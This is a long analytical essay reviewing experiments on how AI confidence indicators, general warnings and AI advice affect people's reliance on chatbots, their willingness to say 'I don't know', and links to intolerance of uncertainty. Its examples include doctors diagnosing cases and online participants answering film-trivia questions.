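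More detailed estimates can also encourage reliance outside medicine, when real earnings are at stake. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a scheduling tool, not a chatbot, that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Some drivers saw a separate estimate for each day instead of one for the week, and others saw a range from a bad week to a good one. The ranges increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by making the tool's errors more visible. More detailed estimates made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they had little trust in it. The drivers may have had a good reason to use daily figures, which are more useful for planning a week, but the extra detail doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

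### A traffic light for each case

It may be enough for a doctor to know which cases to examine again, without knowing which words are doubtful. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, 72 doctors with at least 10 hours of training in using language models diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six.

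Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light in which red meant low confidence. The rating was an average from three other language models of different families, whereas the displays in the previous experiment used GPT-4o mini's own estimates.

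Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016), as judged by reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in. The true benefit could be very small or quite large. In the team's earlier trial with 44 doctors, planted errors lowered scores by an adjusted 14 points, so the cues may recover around half of such a loss. The comparison is loose because the newer trial used a later model and had no group with error-free advice.

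Still, this is one of the more encouraging results for any cue, because the study tested doctors rather than online volunteers and measured how well they reasoned, not what they thought of the system.

The doctors got both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because a benchmark score is the same for every case and a doctor can't use it to identify which recommendation is wrong. In this trial the score could even have misled doctors, because the researchers had added errors to half of the recommendations, and ChatGPT's benchmark score did not reflect those errors.

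A doctor might also have slowed down simply because a coloured light was on the screen. To test this, researchers could show a third group lights in random colours. If those doctors improved as well, the benefit would come from the interruption rather than the information. Cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they can accept advice, relies on interruption alone.

### When the signal is wrong

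The traffic light's accuracy depends on the three models behind it. Planted errors may be fairly easy for them to detect, because someone has changed an otherwise sound recommendation, and a model that can reach the correct diagnosis can detect the change. ChatGPT's own mistakes could be harder to detect. If a misleading case leads ChatGPT to a wrong diagnosis, it may lead the other three models to the same one, and the doctor will see a green light beside it.

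An average difference of 7.6 points over six cases can't show what doctors did when a wrong recommendation had a green light. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a doctor without any light catches 8 of them. With the light, she checks red cases carefully and catches 90% of the errors there, but she checks green cases less carefully and catches only 20%.

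| Wrong recommendations that get a red light | Errors caught under red | Errors caught under green | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 13.8 |
| 6 of 20 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| 4 of 20 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

The light has to turn red for at least 6 of the 20 errors for her to catch as many as she did without it. If it turns red for fewer, she catches fewer errors than before, because green makes her less careful. The example leaves out red lights on correct recommendations, which would slow her down and perhaps lead her to reject some right answers. Trials of such cues should therefore report results separately for each combination of right or wrong advice and right or wrong signal.

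Warren and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence about wrong signals, though it measured opinions rather than decisions. In June 2025, 5,151 adults in the United States who used AI at least monthly each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about houseplant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. Depending on the group, it came with no indicator, a high- or low-confidence label, a more prominent version of that label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for its sources, or icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

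Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those shown a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the indicator affected people's judgment about as much as whether the answer was right.

There was no sign that high confidence raised ratings less for wrong answers than for right ones. Even the wrong answers scored above the middle of the scale on average, although one gave a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high.

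These effects are small, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. A confidence label beside a complete answer evidently has limited influence, as does a hedge in front of one.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if it was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer made a clear difference. But wrong answers reduced trust more when they came with high confidence, partly because trust that starts higher has further to fall. We can learn little from these results about medical use, where people often never find out whether an answer was right.

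Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable. Such indicators would help protect the chatbot's reputation, but they could also cause people to ignore good advice, as impersonal hedges did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A doctor who sees "low confidence" beside a correct warning about a clot may be more likely to dismiss it. If developers make an indicator more cautious without making it more accurate, the result is mostly that people follow less bad advice but ignore more good advice.

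### What a confidence percentage refers to

A percentage avoids the problem that "possible" means near zero to one reader and near 50% to another, but it doesn't specify what the number is a percentage of.

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

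How people interpret "85% confident" beside a chatbot's paragraph about the patient's calf affects what they decide. If they take it to mean that the diagnosis has a 15% chance of being wrong, that risk is far too high to send someone home without a scan. If they take it to mean that most of the paragraph is accurate, the errors could be trivial. They might also take it to mean that somebody or something has already checked the text. A label such as "85% of diagnoses with this rating turned out to be correct" would remove most of the ambiguity, if the developer had the data to support it.

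Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw high or low labels. Since the aim is for people to trust the right answers rather than to trust the system more, this result isn't a reason to avoid percentages. But it shows that asking people which display they like is a poor way to predict how they will respond to it.

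People say they want this information most in medicine. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by the same researchers, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. Warren and colleagues found that people were more sceptical of medical answers than of others, whatever the confidence indicator. They also suggest that the indicators had less effect on medical answers, but this is less clear, because they found no reliable difference in effect between topics when they tested perceived accuracy.

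### Warnings about AI in general

Many chatbots display no confidence score, only a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. A longer message might work better if it explained what kinds of mistakes to expect. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this with 500 adults in the United States. (This is a different team from the one that studied expressions of certainty.)

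In the comparison group, 116 people saw only the usual notice at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described one risk of language models, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some people read about general risks and others about health risks. Half the versions also explained how the models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2, and filled in a questionnaire.

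| | Usual notice | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones reduced it more than the general ones. People's confidence about when to rely on a chatbot fell slightly, though the researchers had predicted a rise, and the fall could be due to chance. Explaining how the models work had no clear effect on trust or confidence.

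Participants' comments suggest why. Many wrote that people should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Unlike a warning about smoking, where the remedy is to stop, a warning that a chatbot is sometimes wrong leaves people to decide whether it is wrong this time. The cards did make familiar warnings more concrete. One person admitted that some of the sample replies had seemed fine until they read about the problem on the card.

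It isn't clear that the cards should have made people more confident. Among people who saw only the usual notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most certain about when to use them, so it may be progress if the cards made such people less certain. In an exploratory analysis, the cards brought less knowledgeable people closer to the more knowledgeable in trust and confidence, and only the more knowledgeable became more confident about when to rely on AI. The researchers measured knowledge with only two questions, so this result needs to be replicated.

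The cards also made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with a disability or condition. For companionship, people preferred the chatbot with or without the cards. So the cards did not put people off AI altogether, although one participant concluded that AI could not be trusted.

All of these measures are self-reports, taken minutes after people had read several examples of AI going wrong, and nobody had to accept or reject an answer. Since trust and reliance are only moderately correlated, a drop of 0.4 points on a trust scale could lead to a much smaller change in behaviour. The experiment also can't show whether the ordinary notice has any effect, because the comparison group saw it too.

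Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students ChatGPT's diagnostic advice with or without the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, report that the warning did not change how much of the advice the students took. This result doesn't rule out a small effect, but it fits the rest of the review, in which general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures compared. Blanchard and colleagues also describe research in which warnings made people more sceptical of AI without reducing the influence of particular false claims.

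One likely reason is that people already know the information in the notice. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, many participants who saw no uncertainty display still checked the answers because they expected AI to make mistakes.

Even if everyone read the notice and took it seriously, it could make them rely on the AI less but couldn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It appears beside both, so its discrimination is 0.5 by design. The invented person, for example, got 79 of 100 cases right with an AI that was right in 80. If a warning made her ten percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether the AI was right or wrong, her relative AI reliance would fall from 0.75 to 0.65 and her relative self-reliance would rise from 0.40 to 0.50. She would then get 60 + 20 × 0.65 + 10 × 0.50 = 78 cases right, one fewer than before. With a less accurate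 AI, the same warning could help her.

Information about where a system tends to fail can be more useful. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which short descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. The doctor might be told that the system "often underestimates the risk of clots in young patients". This would help her if the errors follow a known pattern, and she would need a new description if the developer replaced the model.

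## The willingness to say "I don't know"

In most of the experiments so far, people had to give a final answer, which the researchers scored as right or wrong. The doctor with the swollen-calf patient can instead decide that she doesn't know what is wrong and order the scan. Psychologists call declining to answer "judgment suspension." It is often the best response to a doubtful text, because someone who has no better answer of her own can still avoid repeating a wrong one. Shaw and Nave did not measure it in their puzzle experiments, so their results can't show whether AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance.

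### When it pays to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, model the decision to answer with a confidence threshold. A person thinks of her best answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it if that probability is above her threshold. Otherwise she says "I don't know". She sets the threshold according to what she gains from a right answer and loses from a wrong one.

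Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one loses 10 cents and "I don't know" earns nothing. If her answer has a probability p of being right, she can expect to earn

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

by giving it. That is more than zero only if p is above 50%, so 50% is the best threshold. If a wrong answer cost her a dollar instead, the best threshold would be 100/110, or about 91%.

In medicine, saying "I don't know" often has some value because it leads to a test. If declining were worth 5 cents in this example, she should answer only when 20p − 10 is more than 5, or when p is above 75%. A doctor who can get a scan today should therefore be surer before calling the problem a strain than a doctor who has no scanner.

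Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa. The students answered 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first Roman emperor, and rated how likely each answer was to be right. They then retook the test for money, with the option to skip questions. For one group, a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned; for the other, it cost ten times as much. The researchers worked out each student's threshold from the answers they gave and withheld. The average threshold was 61% in the first group, where the best was 50%, and 84% in the second, where the best was 91%. The students adjusted to the payoffs, but not enough. A single threshold per student accounted for 92% of the decisions to answer or skip.

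Skipping questions can reduce the number of correct answers people give. Students who had to recall the answers, rather than choose from a list, got 46.7% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions and the payoffs were even, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right, but they answered only 38.0% of all the questions correctly because they had withheld some correct answers.

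A threshold also protects people only if they feel less sure when they are wrong. In a second experiment, with 30 students, some of the questions were deceptive. Many people, for example, confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia, although it is Canberra. On the deceptive questions, the students were 32% confident on average, but only 12% of their answers were right. On ordinary questions, they were 31% confident and 28% of their answers were right. Their thresholds were about the same for both, at 63% and 68%, so they were about as careful with the deceptive questions, but their confidence was no longer much help in deciding which answers to withhold.

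AI text could therefore stop a doctor from saying "I don't know" by making her more confident in an answer or by making her willing to answer with less confidence than usual. An overconfident doctor needs better information about whether the text is right, but one who has lowered her threshold may already suspect that the text is wrong, and needs a reason to act on her doubt.

### Film questions with wrong answers

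*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed when Capraro discussed it with IBM Think, IBM's online magazine.

Every participant received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave a question blank or write "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that a language model trained on text would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, for example, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo, but the model once answered that she drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflects her practical, resourceful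 nature.

In Study 1a, some of the 314 participants could send each question to the model and others had no AI. About 10% of the requests failed, so for Study 1b, with 310 participants, the researchers stored three of the model's answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked.

In Studies 2 to 4, with 812, 843 and 853 people, half the participants played for money. As in the example above, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence after each question. In Study 3, they did not rate their confidence, but those playing for money saw a reminder of the payoffs at every question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared without participants having to ask for it.

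| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3 | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| 4, advice shown unasked | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
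| 4, advice shown unasked | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

In every comparison, people with AI advice declined to answer far less often. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared without their asking for it, as it now does at the top of many web search results.

Across Studies 2 to 4, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. With AI, the share of wrong answers roughly doubled, from about 45% to 89%. Because the share of right answers fell, some participants must have given the AI's answer to questions they would otherwise have got right, not only to questions they had no idea about.

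People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, their confidence without stakes averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. With stakes, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7.

### What money changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. For instance, if money had raised the rate by ten percentage points among people without AI and by two points among people with it, the eight-point difference would have been the interaction they expected.

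The effect of higher stakes on how often people said "I don't know" did not differ significantly with and without AI in Studies 2, 3, or 4. In Study 3, higher stakes raised the rate by 8.9 percentage points without AI and 6.2 points with it, and both increases were statistically significant. In Study 4, the increases were 4.8 points without AI and 6.0 points with it, and only the increase with AI was significant. Neither increase was significant in Study 2.

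That doesn't prove that AI and money act independently. Given the margin of error in Study 3, AI could have weakened the effect of stakes by as much as 11 points or strengthened it by 5. The result also depends on measuring the change in percentage points rather than as a ratio. In the same study, people with AI declined more than four times as often when money was at stake, while the rate for people without AI rose by less than a third. By that measure, money had a larger effect on people with AI. But they started from such a low rate that they still declined 33 points less often than people without AI.

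Money also made people use the AI less. In Study 2 they asked for its answer on 4.93 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.44 when nothing was at stake, and in Study 3 the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. Accuracy among people with AI rose in all three studies. In Study 4 everyone was shown the advice, so more people must have read and rejected it.

The payoffs allow a rough estimate of what the AI cost people. The calculation depends on whether "17.3% right" means 17.3% of all six questions or of the answers people gave. It seems to mean all six, because the accuracy figures in Study 2 cover all 812 participants, and someone who declined every question would have no score under the other reading. With stakes and AI, then, people got 17.3% right, declined 1.8% and got the remaining 80.9% wrong:

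10 × (0.173 − 0.809) = −6.4 cents per question

People without AI got 33.4% of questions right and 45.5% wrong, and lost an average of 1.2 cents per question. Over six questions, that adds up to a loss of about 7 cents, compared with about 38 cents for people with AI. Someone who wrote "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing.

The drop in "I don't know" answers explains only part of the difference in earnings. The AI group declined to answer 19.3 percentage points less often, and replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer costs 10 cents, so this lost them about 1.9 cents per question. They also got 16.1 points fewer questions right, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one costs 20 cents, so this lost them about 3.2 cents per question. In this study, people therefore lost more money by giving up right answers, a problem earlier experiments had already found, than from the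 more striking drop in "I don't know" answers.

The people without AI did not judge very well when to answer either. In Study 2 with stakes, only 42% of their answers were right, but answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. They should have said "I don't know" more often, so the rate at which they said it is a useful comparison but not an ideal.

### Did the threshold move?

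Marcoccia and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that a fluent answer lowers the confidence people require before they respond. The confidence ratings suggest a simpler explanation. If people with AI were about 75% confident on average, most of their answers would have cleared a threshold of 50%, or even the 61% that Koriat and Goldsmith's students used at the same payoffs. The AI's text may have made people confident in a wrong answer without changing their threshold, as the question about Australia's capital did.

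In Study 2, the threshold for answering also had little room to fall. People without AI or stakes answered 83% of the questions, and their average confidence in those answers was at most 36%, even assuming that everyone who declined reported zero confidence. They were already willing to guess, perhaps because there was no penalty for being wrong. The researchers suspect that asking for a confidence rating also encouraged guessing, which would explain why people declined less often here than in the other studies. Only this study measured confidence, so we don't know how confident people were in the studies where "I don't know" was more common.

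Koriat and Goldsmith's method could settle whether AI text changes how confident people need to be before they give an answer. Participants would read the AI's text, answer every question and rate their confidence, then choose which answers to withdraw when money is at stake. If people with and without AI withdraw answers below about the same level of confidence, the AI has not changed their threshold.

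Marcoccia and colleagues leave open three explanations for why people stopped declining. People may trust the AI. Having an answer available may make the drawbacks of committing to one seem smaller. Or fluent text may suppress the feeling of doubt that would normally make someone pause. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but each leads to different predictions.

If trust is responsible, participants should say "I don't know" much more often when the same sentence comes from a source they don't trust. Researchers could test this by attributing the sentence to a stranger who has never seen the film, or by telling participants that the AI gets about one in ten of these questions right.

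People may be more willing to answer despite their doubts, perhaps because a wrong answer seems more excusable when a machine suggested it, or because they now have something to type. They would then need less confidence to answer, without necessarily becoming more confident. This can't be the whole explanation, since confidence rose a great deal. Researchers could test whether it contributes by having participants justify each answer to another person and seeing whether they decline to answer more often.

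To test fluency, researchers could again compare a bare label with full prose. For a question about the animal on the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, the label would be "boar", and the prose would be the model's original reply, which adds that the boar recurs in the series and names the ship's captain. Invented details can also look like evidence, so a third group should see the same details in clumsy sentences. Trust, cost and fluency could all contribute, and a doctor who trusts a chatbot may be more easily impressed by its prose.

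As in the Pakistani trial, no group saw the wrong answers from a source other than the AI, so the effect may not be specific to AI. Capraro told IBM Think that the behaviour looked "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether", in contrast to how people usually treat human advice. But research on human advice mostly measures how far people move from their own initial estimate. That measure doesn't suit a question like the colour of a cartoon turtle, where someone may have no initial estimate and can't move partway towards an answer.

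An older experiment on internet access found the opposite effect. In *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, Risko and his colleagues asked people whether they knew the answers to general-knowledge questions. When participants had internet access, they had to look up anything they didn't know. According to the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things*, the roughly 100 participants were about 5% more likely to say they did not know when they had access. The effect is small, but it suggests that having information within reach doesn't always make people overclaim. In Risko's experiment, people had to say "I don't know" before they could search for the answer. In the film experiments, the AI's answer was available before people decided, so they gained nothing by admitting ignorance.

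### Trivial questions and unreliable advice

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants, like those in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, did not know how poor the advice was, and other chatbots might have given them better advice. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but were often right on the others.

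At these payoffs, copying an AI earns money on average whenever it is right more than half the time. Someone who copied every answer from an AI that was right 80% of the time would earn 6 cents a question, far more than people earned alone. Saying "I don't know" less often would then be an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people say it as rarely when the advice is usually right. Even if they do, a doctor would want to notice when a generally good chatbot is likely to be wrong, and the film experiments suggest she might not. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because they included almost no good advice for people to distinguish from the bad.

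A few of the stored answers also counted as right. One of the 18 said the turtle was green, which the researchers' answer key accepts. Another gave the football uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Someone who copied the AI every time would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%. People with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, so as a group they did about as well as if they had copied every answer.

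The researchers counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know", along with explicit admissions, so some of the people who "suspended judgment" may just have been in a hurry. The AI gave such people a quick answer to copy, which would reduce the count without affecting anyone's willingness to admit ignorance. However, a tentative reply such as "green?" counted as an answer, although the person was clearly unsure.

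People can also protect themselves by being vague. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) describe how unsure people control how precise their answers are, as well as whether they answer. The answer key allowed this too, since "a car" counted as right for Monica's Toyota. Instead of "muscle strain", a doctor can write "swollen calf, cause unclear", which is precise enough to justify a scan. An experiment that only counts answers and refusals would miss a change from the vaguer note to the more specific one.

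The researchers did not record whether participants, who were at their own computers, looked for answers elsewhere. Those without AI could have searched the web or opened a chatbot in another window. In Study 2, stakes raised accuracy among people without AI from 27.6% to 33.4%. Koriat and Goldsmith note that paying people generally doesn't help them remember more, so some participants may have looked the answers up. Studies 3 and 4 found no such increase, however. This possibility also affects the conclusion that people can use their own judgment when motivated, because some of those who rejected the AI's advice when money was at stake may have found a better source rather than remembered the film. For a doctor, looking something up is a good way to respond to doubt, but it requires time and a reliable source.

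Participants could win at most 60 cents, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Larger stakes might make people decline to answer more often, as small stakes did in Study 3. But doctors have reasons not to say "I don't know" that these participants didn't have, such as patients who expect an answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that users may pick up the habit from the model, because a language model must always produce an output and does not suspend judgment. That is too strong, because the output can be "I don't know". In *When Confidence Fails*, models could answer that they had insufficient information, and sometimes did. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers instructed models to decline to answer whenever their confidence fell below a set level, much as people do in Koriat and Goldsmith's model.

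Researchers could therefore repeat the film experiments with an AI that declines the questions it is likely to get wrong. If people copied its refusals as readily as they copied its answers, they would say "I don't know" more often. Or they might ignore the refusals and guess, as many did without AI. The experiments did not include this version, and IBM Think points out that they did not test uncertainty labels, source links or competing answers either.

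## Intolerance of uncertainty

People differ greatly in intolerance of uncertainty, a lasting tendency to find uncertain situations distressing and hard to act in. Two doctors could be equally unsure whether a patient with a swollen calf has a clot, but one could be much more bothered by not knowing. The distress doesn't depend on danger, and Appel and Gerlach (2025) note in *Intolerance of uncertainty causally affects indecisiveness* that it can occur even with pleasant surprises.

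Researchers often measure intolerance of uncertainty with a questionnaire of 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all characteristic of me") to 5 ("entirely characteristic of me"). Seven statements are about distress over what may come, and the other five are about being unable to act. *Self-Concept Clarity and AI Anxiety in Graduate Students* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives "Unforeseen events upset me greatly" as an example of the first kind and "When it's time to act, uncertainty paralyses me" as an example of the second. A doctor who scores high on the distress statements might send a patient home and worry all evening, while one who scores high on the others might be unable to choose between sending the patient home and ordering a scan.

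In practice, the two parts measure much the same thing. In *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention* (Yu, 2026), one general factor accounted for about 75% of the shared variation in 504 Chinese students' answers to the 12 statements. Most studies can therefore use the total score. But the total score would not distinguish a doctor who keeps looking for information from one who freezes, and the two might use a chatbot quite differently.

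### Ambiguity aversion

Intolerance of uncertainty is easy to confuse with ambiguity aversion, which is a preference between bets. Suppose a bet pays $100 for drawing a red ball, and people can draw from either of the earlier urns. One has 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other has 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. Most people choose the urn with the known mix, and most also choose it when the bet pays for black instead.

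Beliefs about the second urn can't explain both choices. Someone who avoids it when betting on red because she thinks it has fewer than 50 red balls must also think it has more than 50 black ones, so she should choose it when betting on black. Daniel Ellsberg used examples like this in 1961 to argue that people dislike the unknown odds themselves.

Someone can have this preference without feeling distress. A person with high intolerance of uncertainty may be uncomfortable with both urns, because even knowing the odds doesn't tell her which ball she will draw.

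Ambiguity aversion and intolerance of uncertainty could lead to different reactions to a chatbot. A doctor who is averse to ambiguity might avoid a chatbot because nobody has measured its error rate. If the developer published a reliable figure, that objection would disappear. A doctor who is intolerant of uncertainty might get little relief from the figure, because even if she knew the error rate was 10%, she still wouldn't know whether the chatbot was wrong about this patient.

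*How people say they feel about uncertainty does not match how they decide*, a research group's summary of its own experiment, gives another reason to keep the trait separate from choices between bets. The researchers considered three ways the trait might affect decisions: people might give bad outcomes too much weight, misjudge the probability of rare events, or dislike missing information. Among 100 participants, self-reported intolerance of uncertainty was not associated with how they decided. A study of this size could easily miss a weak association, but the result is a reason for caution about predicting people's choices from questionnaire scores.

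### Experiments on indecisiveness

If intolerance of uncertainty makes it harder to decide, people who have more of it may have more reason to let a chatbot decide for them. To test whether it makes deciding harder, Appel and Gerlach tried to change how intolerant of uncertainty people felt at that moment. They recruited 301 German speakers online and randomly divided them into three groups. Each group read about a fictional woman called Sarah and wrote advice for her.

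In one group, Sarah was reckless about uncertainty, and participants advised her to take it more seriously. In another, she was overcautious, and they advised her to tolerate it better. The control group advised her on her eating habits. The exercise relies on people being influenced by their own arguments.

Participants then faced two decisions. One was an important choice they had not yet made in their own lives, such as whether to change jobs. The other was a choice between four lotteries with real prizes, ranging from a 40% chance of £4 to a 10% chance of £16. All four were worth about £1.60 on average, so more thought could not increase anyone's expected winnings. For each decision, participants rated statements such as "I become anxious when making this decision".

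In *The Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty on Indecisiveness*, Appel, Mattes and Gerlach (2026) repeated the experiment with 154 people who had anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder or both, this time without a control group.

| | Advised Sarah to be less tolerant | Advised Sarah to be more tolerant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General sample** | | | |
| Intolerance at that moment (0 to 100) | 56.6 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
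| Indecisiveness, lottery (11 to 55) | 22.7 | 18.7 | 21.1 |
| Indecisiveness, own decision (11 to 55) | 36.3 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| **Clinical sample** | | | |
| Intolerance at that moment (0 to 100) | 63.0 | 53.8 | – |
| Indecisiveness, lottery (11 to 55) | 34.2 | 34.3 | – |
| Indecisiveness, own decision (11 to 55) | 44.5 | 43.9 | – |

In the general sample, people who had argued for less tolerance of uncertainty were more indecisive than those who had argued for more. Across both decisions, the exercise accounted for about 7% of the variation between these two groups (partial η² = 0.070). The difference was moderate for the lottery (d = 0.54, about half a standard deviation) but small for people's own decisions (d = 0.23), where it could be due to chance.

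The control group makes this result harder to interpret. People who argued for less tolerance became more intolerant of uncertainty than the control group, but not clearly more indecisive. Those who argued for more tolerance were less indecisive than the control group, but no less intolerant. If the exercise worked by changing intolerance, the two measures should have changed together. Perhaps writing that uncertain things usually turn out fine makes people more relaxed about a small lottery. The comparisons with the control group were also fragile, since they reversed when Appel and Gerlach excluded 12 people with unusual answers.

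In the clinical sample, the exercise raised momentary intolerance of uncertainty (d = 0.41) but had no significant overall effect on indecisiveness (p = 0.841). Appel and colleagues still report an indirect effect, because the exercise raised intolerance and people who felt more intolerant also felt more indecisive. The link between intolerance and indecisiveness is only a correlation, since the researchers did not randomly assign people to levels of intolerance, and something else, such as a bad day, could have raised both. The researchers also urge caution about inferring cause.

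A short writing exercise about a fictional person is a weak way to change a lasting trait, so longer treatments might have larger effects. But on current evidence, intolerance of uncertainty probably contributes a little to indecisiveness. The experiments didn't test whether indecisive people turn to AI.

### Surveys about AI

*From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari et al., 2026) reports a July 2023 survey of 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. People who were more intolerant of uncertainty tended to be more afraid of AI. The two parts of the intolerance scale, distress about the future and being unable to act, had correlations of 0.24 and 0.20 with fear, so individually they accounted for only about 6% and 4% of the variation in fear.

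The survey asked about fear of autonomous robots and AI, such as "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". Someone could be frightened by that idea and still ask a chatbot about a rash. Kerbage and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which people who feared the technology also saw benefits in it, so they sometimes chose to use it anyway.

Yu's late-2025 survey of first-year students asked specifically about generative AI. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on intolerance of uncertainty scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on worry about privacy (β = 0.300) and about whether the output was reliable (β = 0.308). These worries had no stable association with a weaker intention to use AI, contrary to Yu's expectation.

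If anything, students who were more intolerant of uncertainty intended to use AI more. The direct association was positive (β = 0.166), but Yu had not predicted it, and it was weaker and not statistically significant at the 5% level under another method of analysis (β = 0.100, p = 0.058). Students' intention to use AI was much more strongly associated with how useful they thought it was (β = 0.602).

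These surveys can't show cause because they measured everything at once and didn't randomly assign participants to conditions. General anxiety could raise scores on both intolerance of uncertainty and fear of AI. The influence could also run the other way, and Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, raise the possibility that confident, personalised answers make people less tolerant of uncertainty. Neither sample represents the general population. The Arabic-speaking participants were 21 years old on average and shared the survey link with people they knew, and about three-quarters of the participants in both surveys were women.

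### Two opposite predictions

People with high intolerance of uncertainty might rely on AI more or less than other people do, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

People who are intolerant of uncertainty might seek an AI answer to end the doubt. Appel and Gerlach describe an experiment by Luhmann and colleagues in which people higher in this trait more often chose a gamble with a lower value and a smaller chance of winning, apparently to avoid a short, unpredictable wait. People who give up money to end uncertainty a little sooner might also accept a doubtful answer because it is immediate and definite. In the film experiments, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they had an AI answer, and those who dislike uncertainty most may be especially quick to accept one.

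Alternatively, they might avoid AI because it adds a new doubt. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a patient has a clot also has to wonder whether the chatbot is right. The students' worries about reliability fit this prediction, but their intention to use AI fits the first one.

People with a high intolerance of uncertainty might also consult AI often without trusting it much. Appel and colleagues cite research in which people high in this trait checked uncertain things more. Someone like this could ask a chatbot, search the web and then ask a colleague. Their frequent use of AI would look like dependence in a survey, but they might be harder to mislead than someone who asked once and believed the answer.

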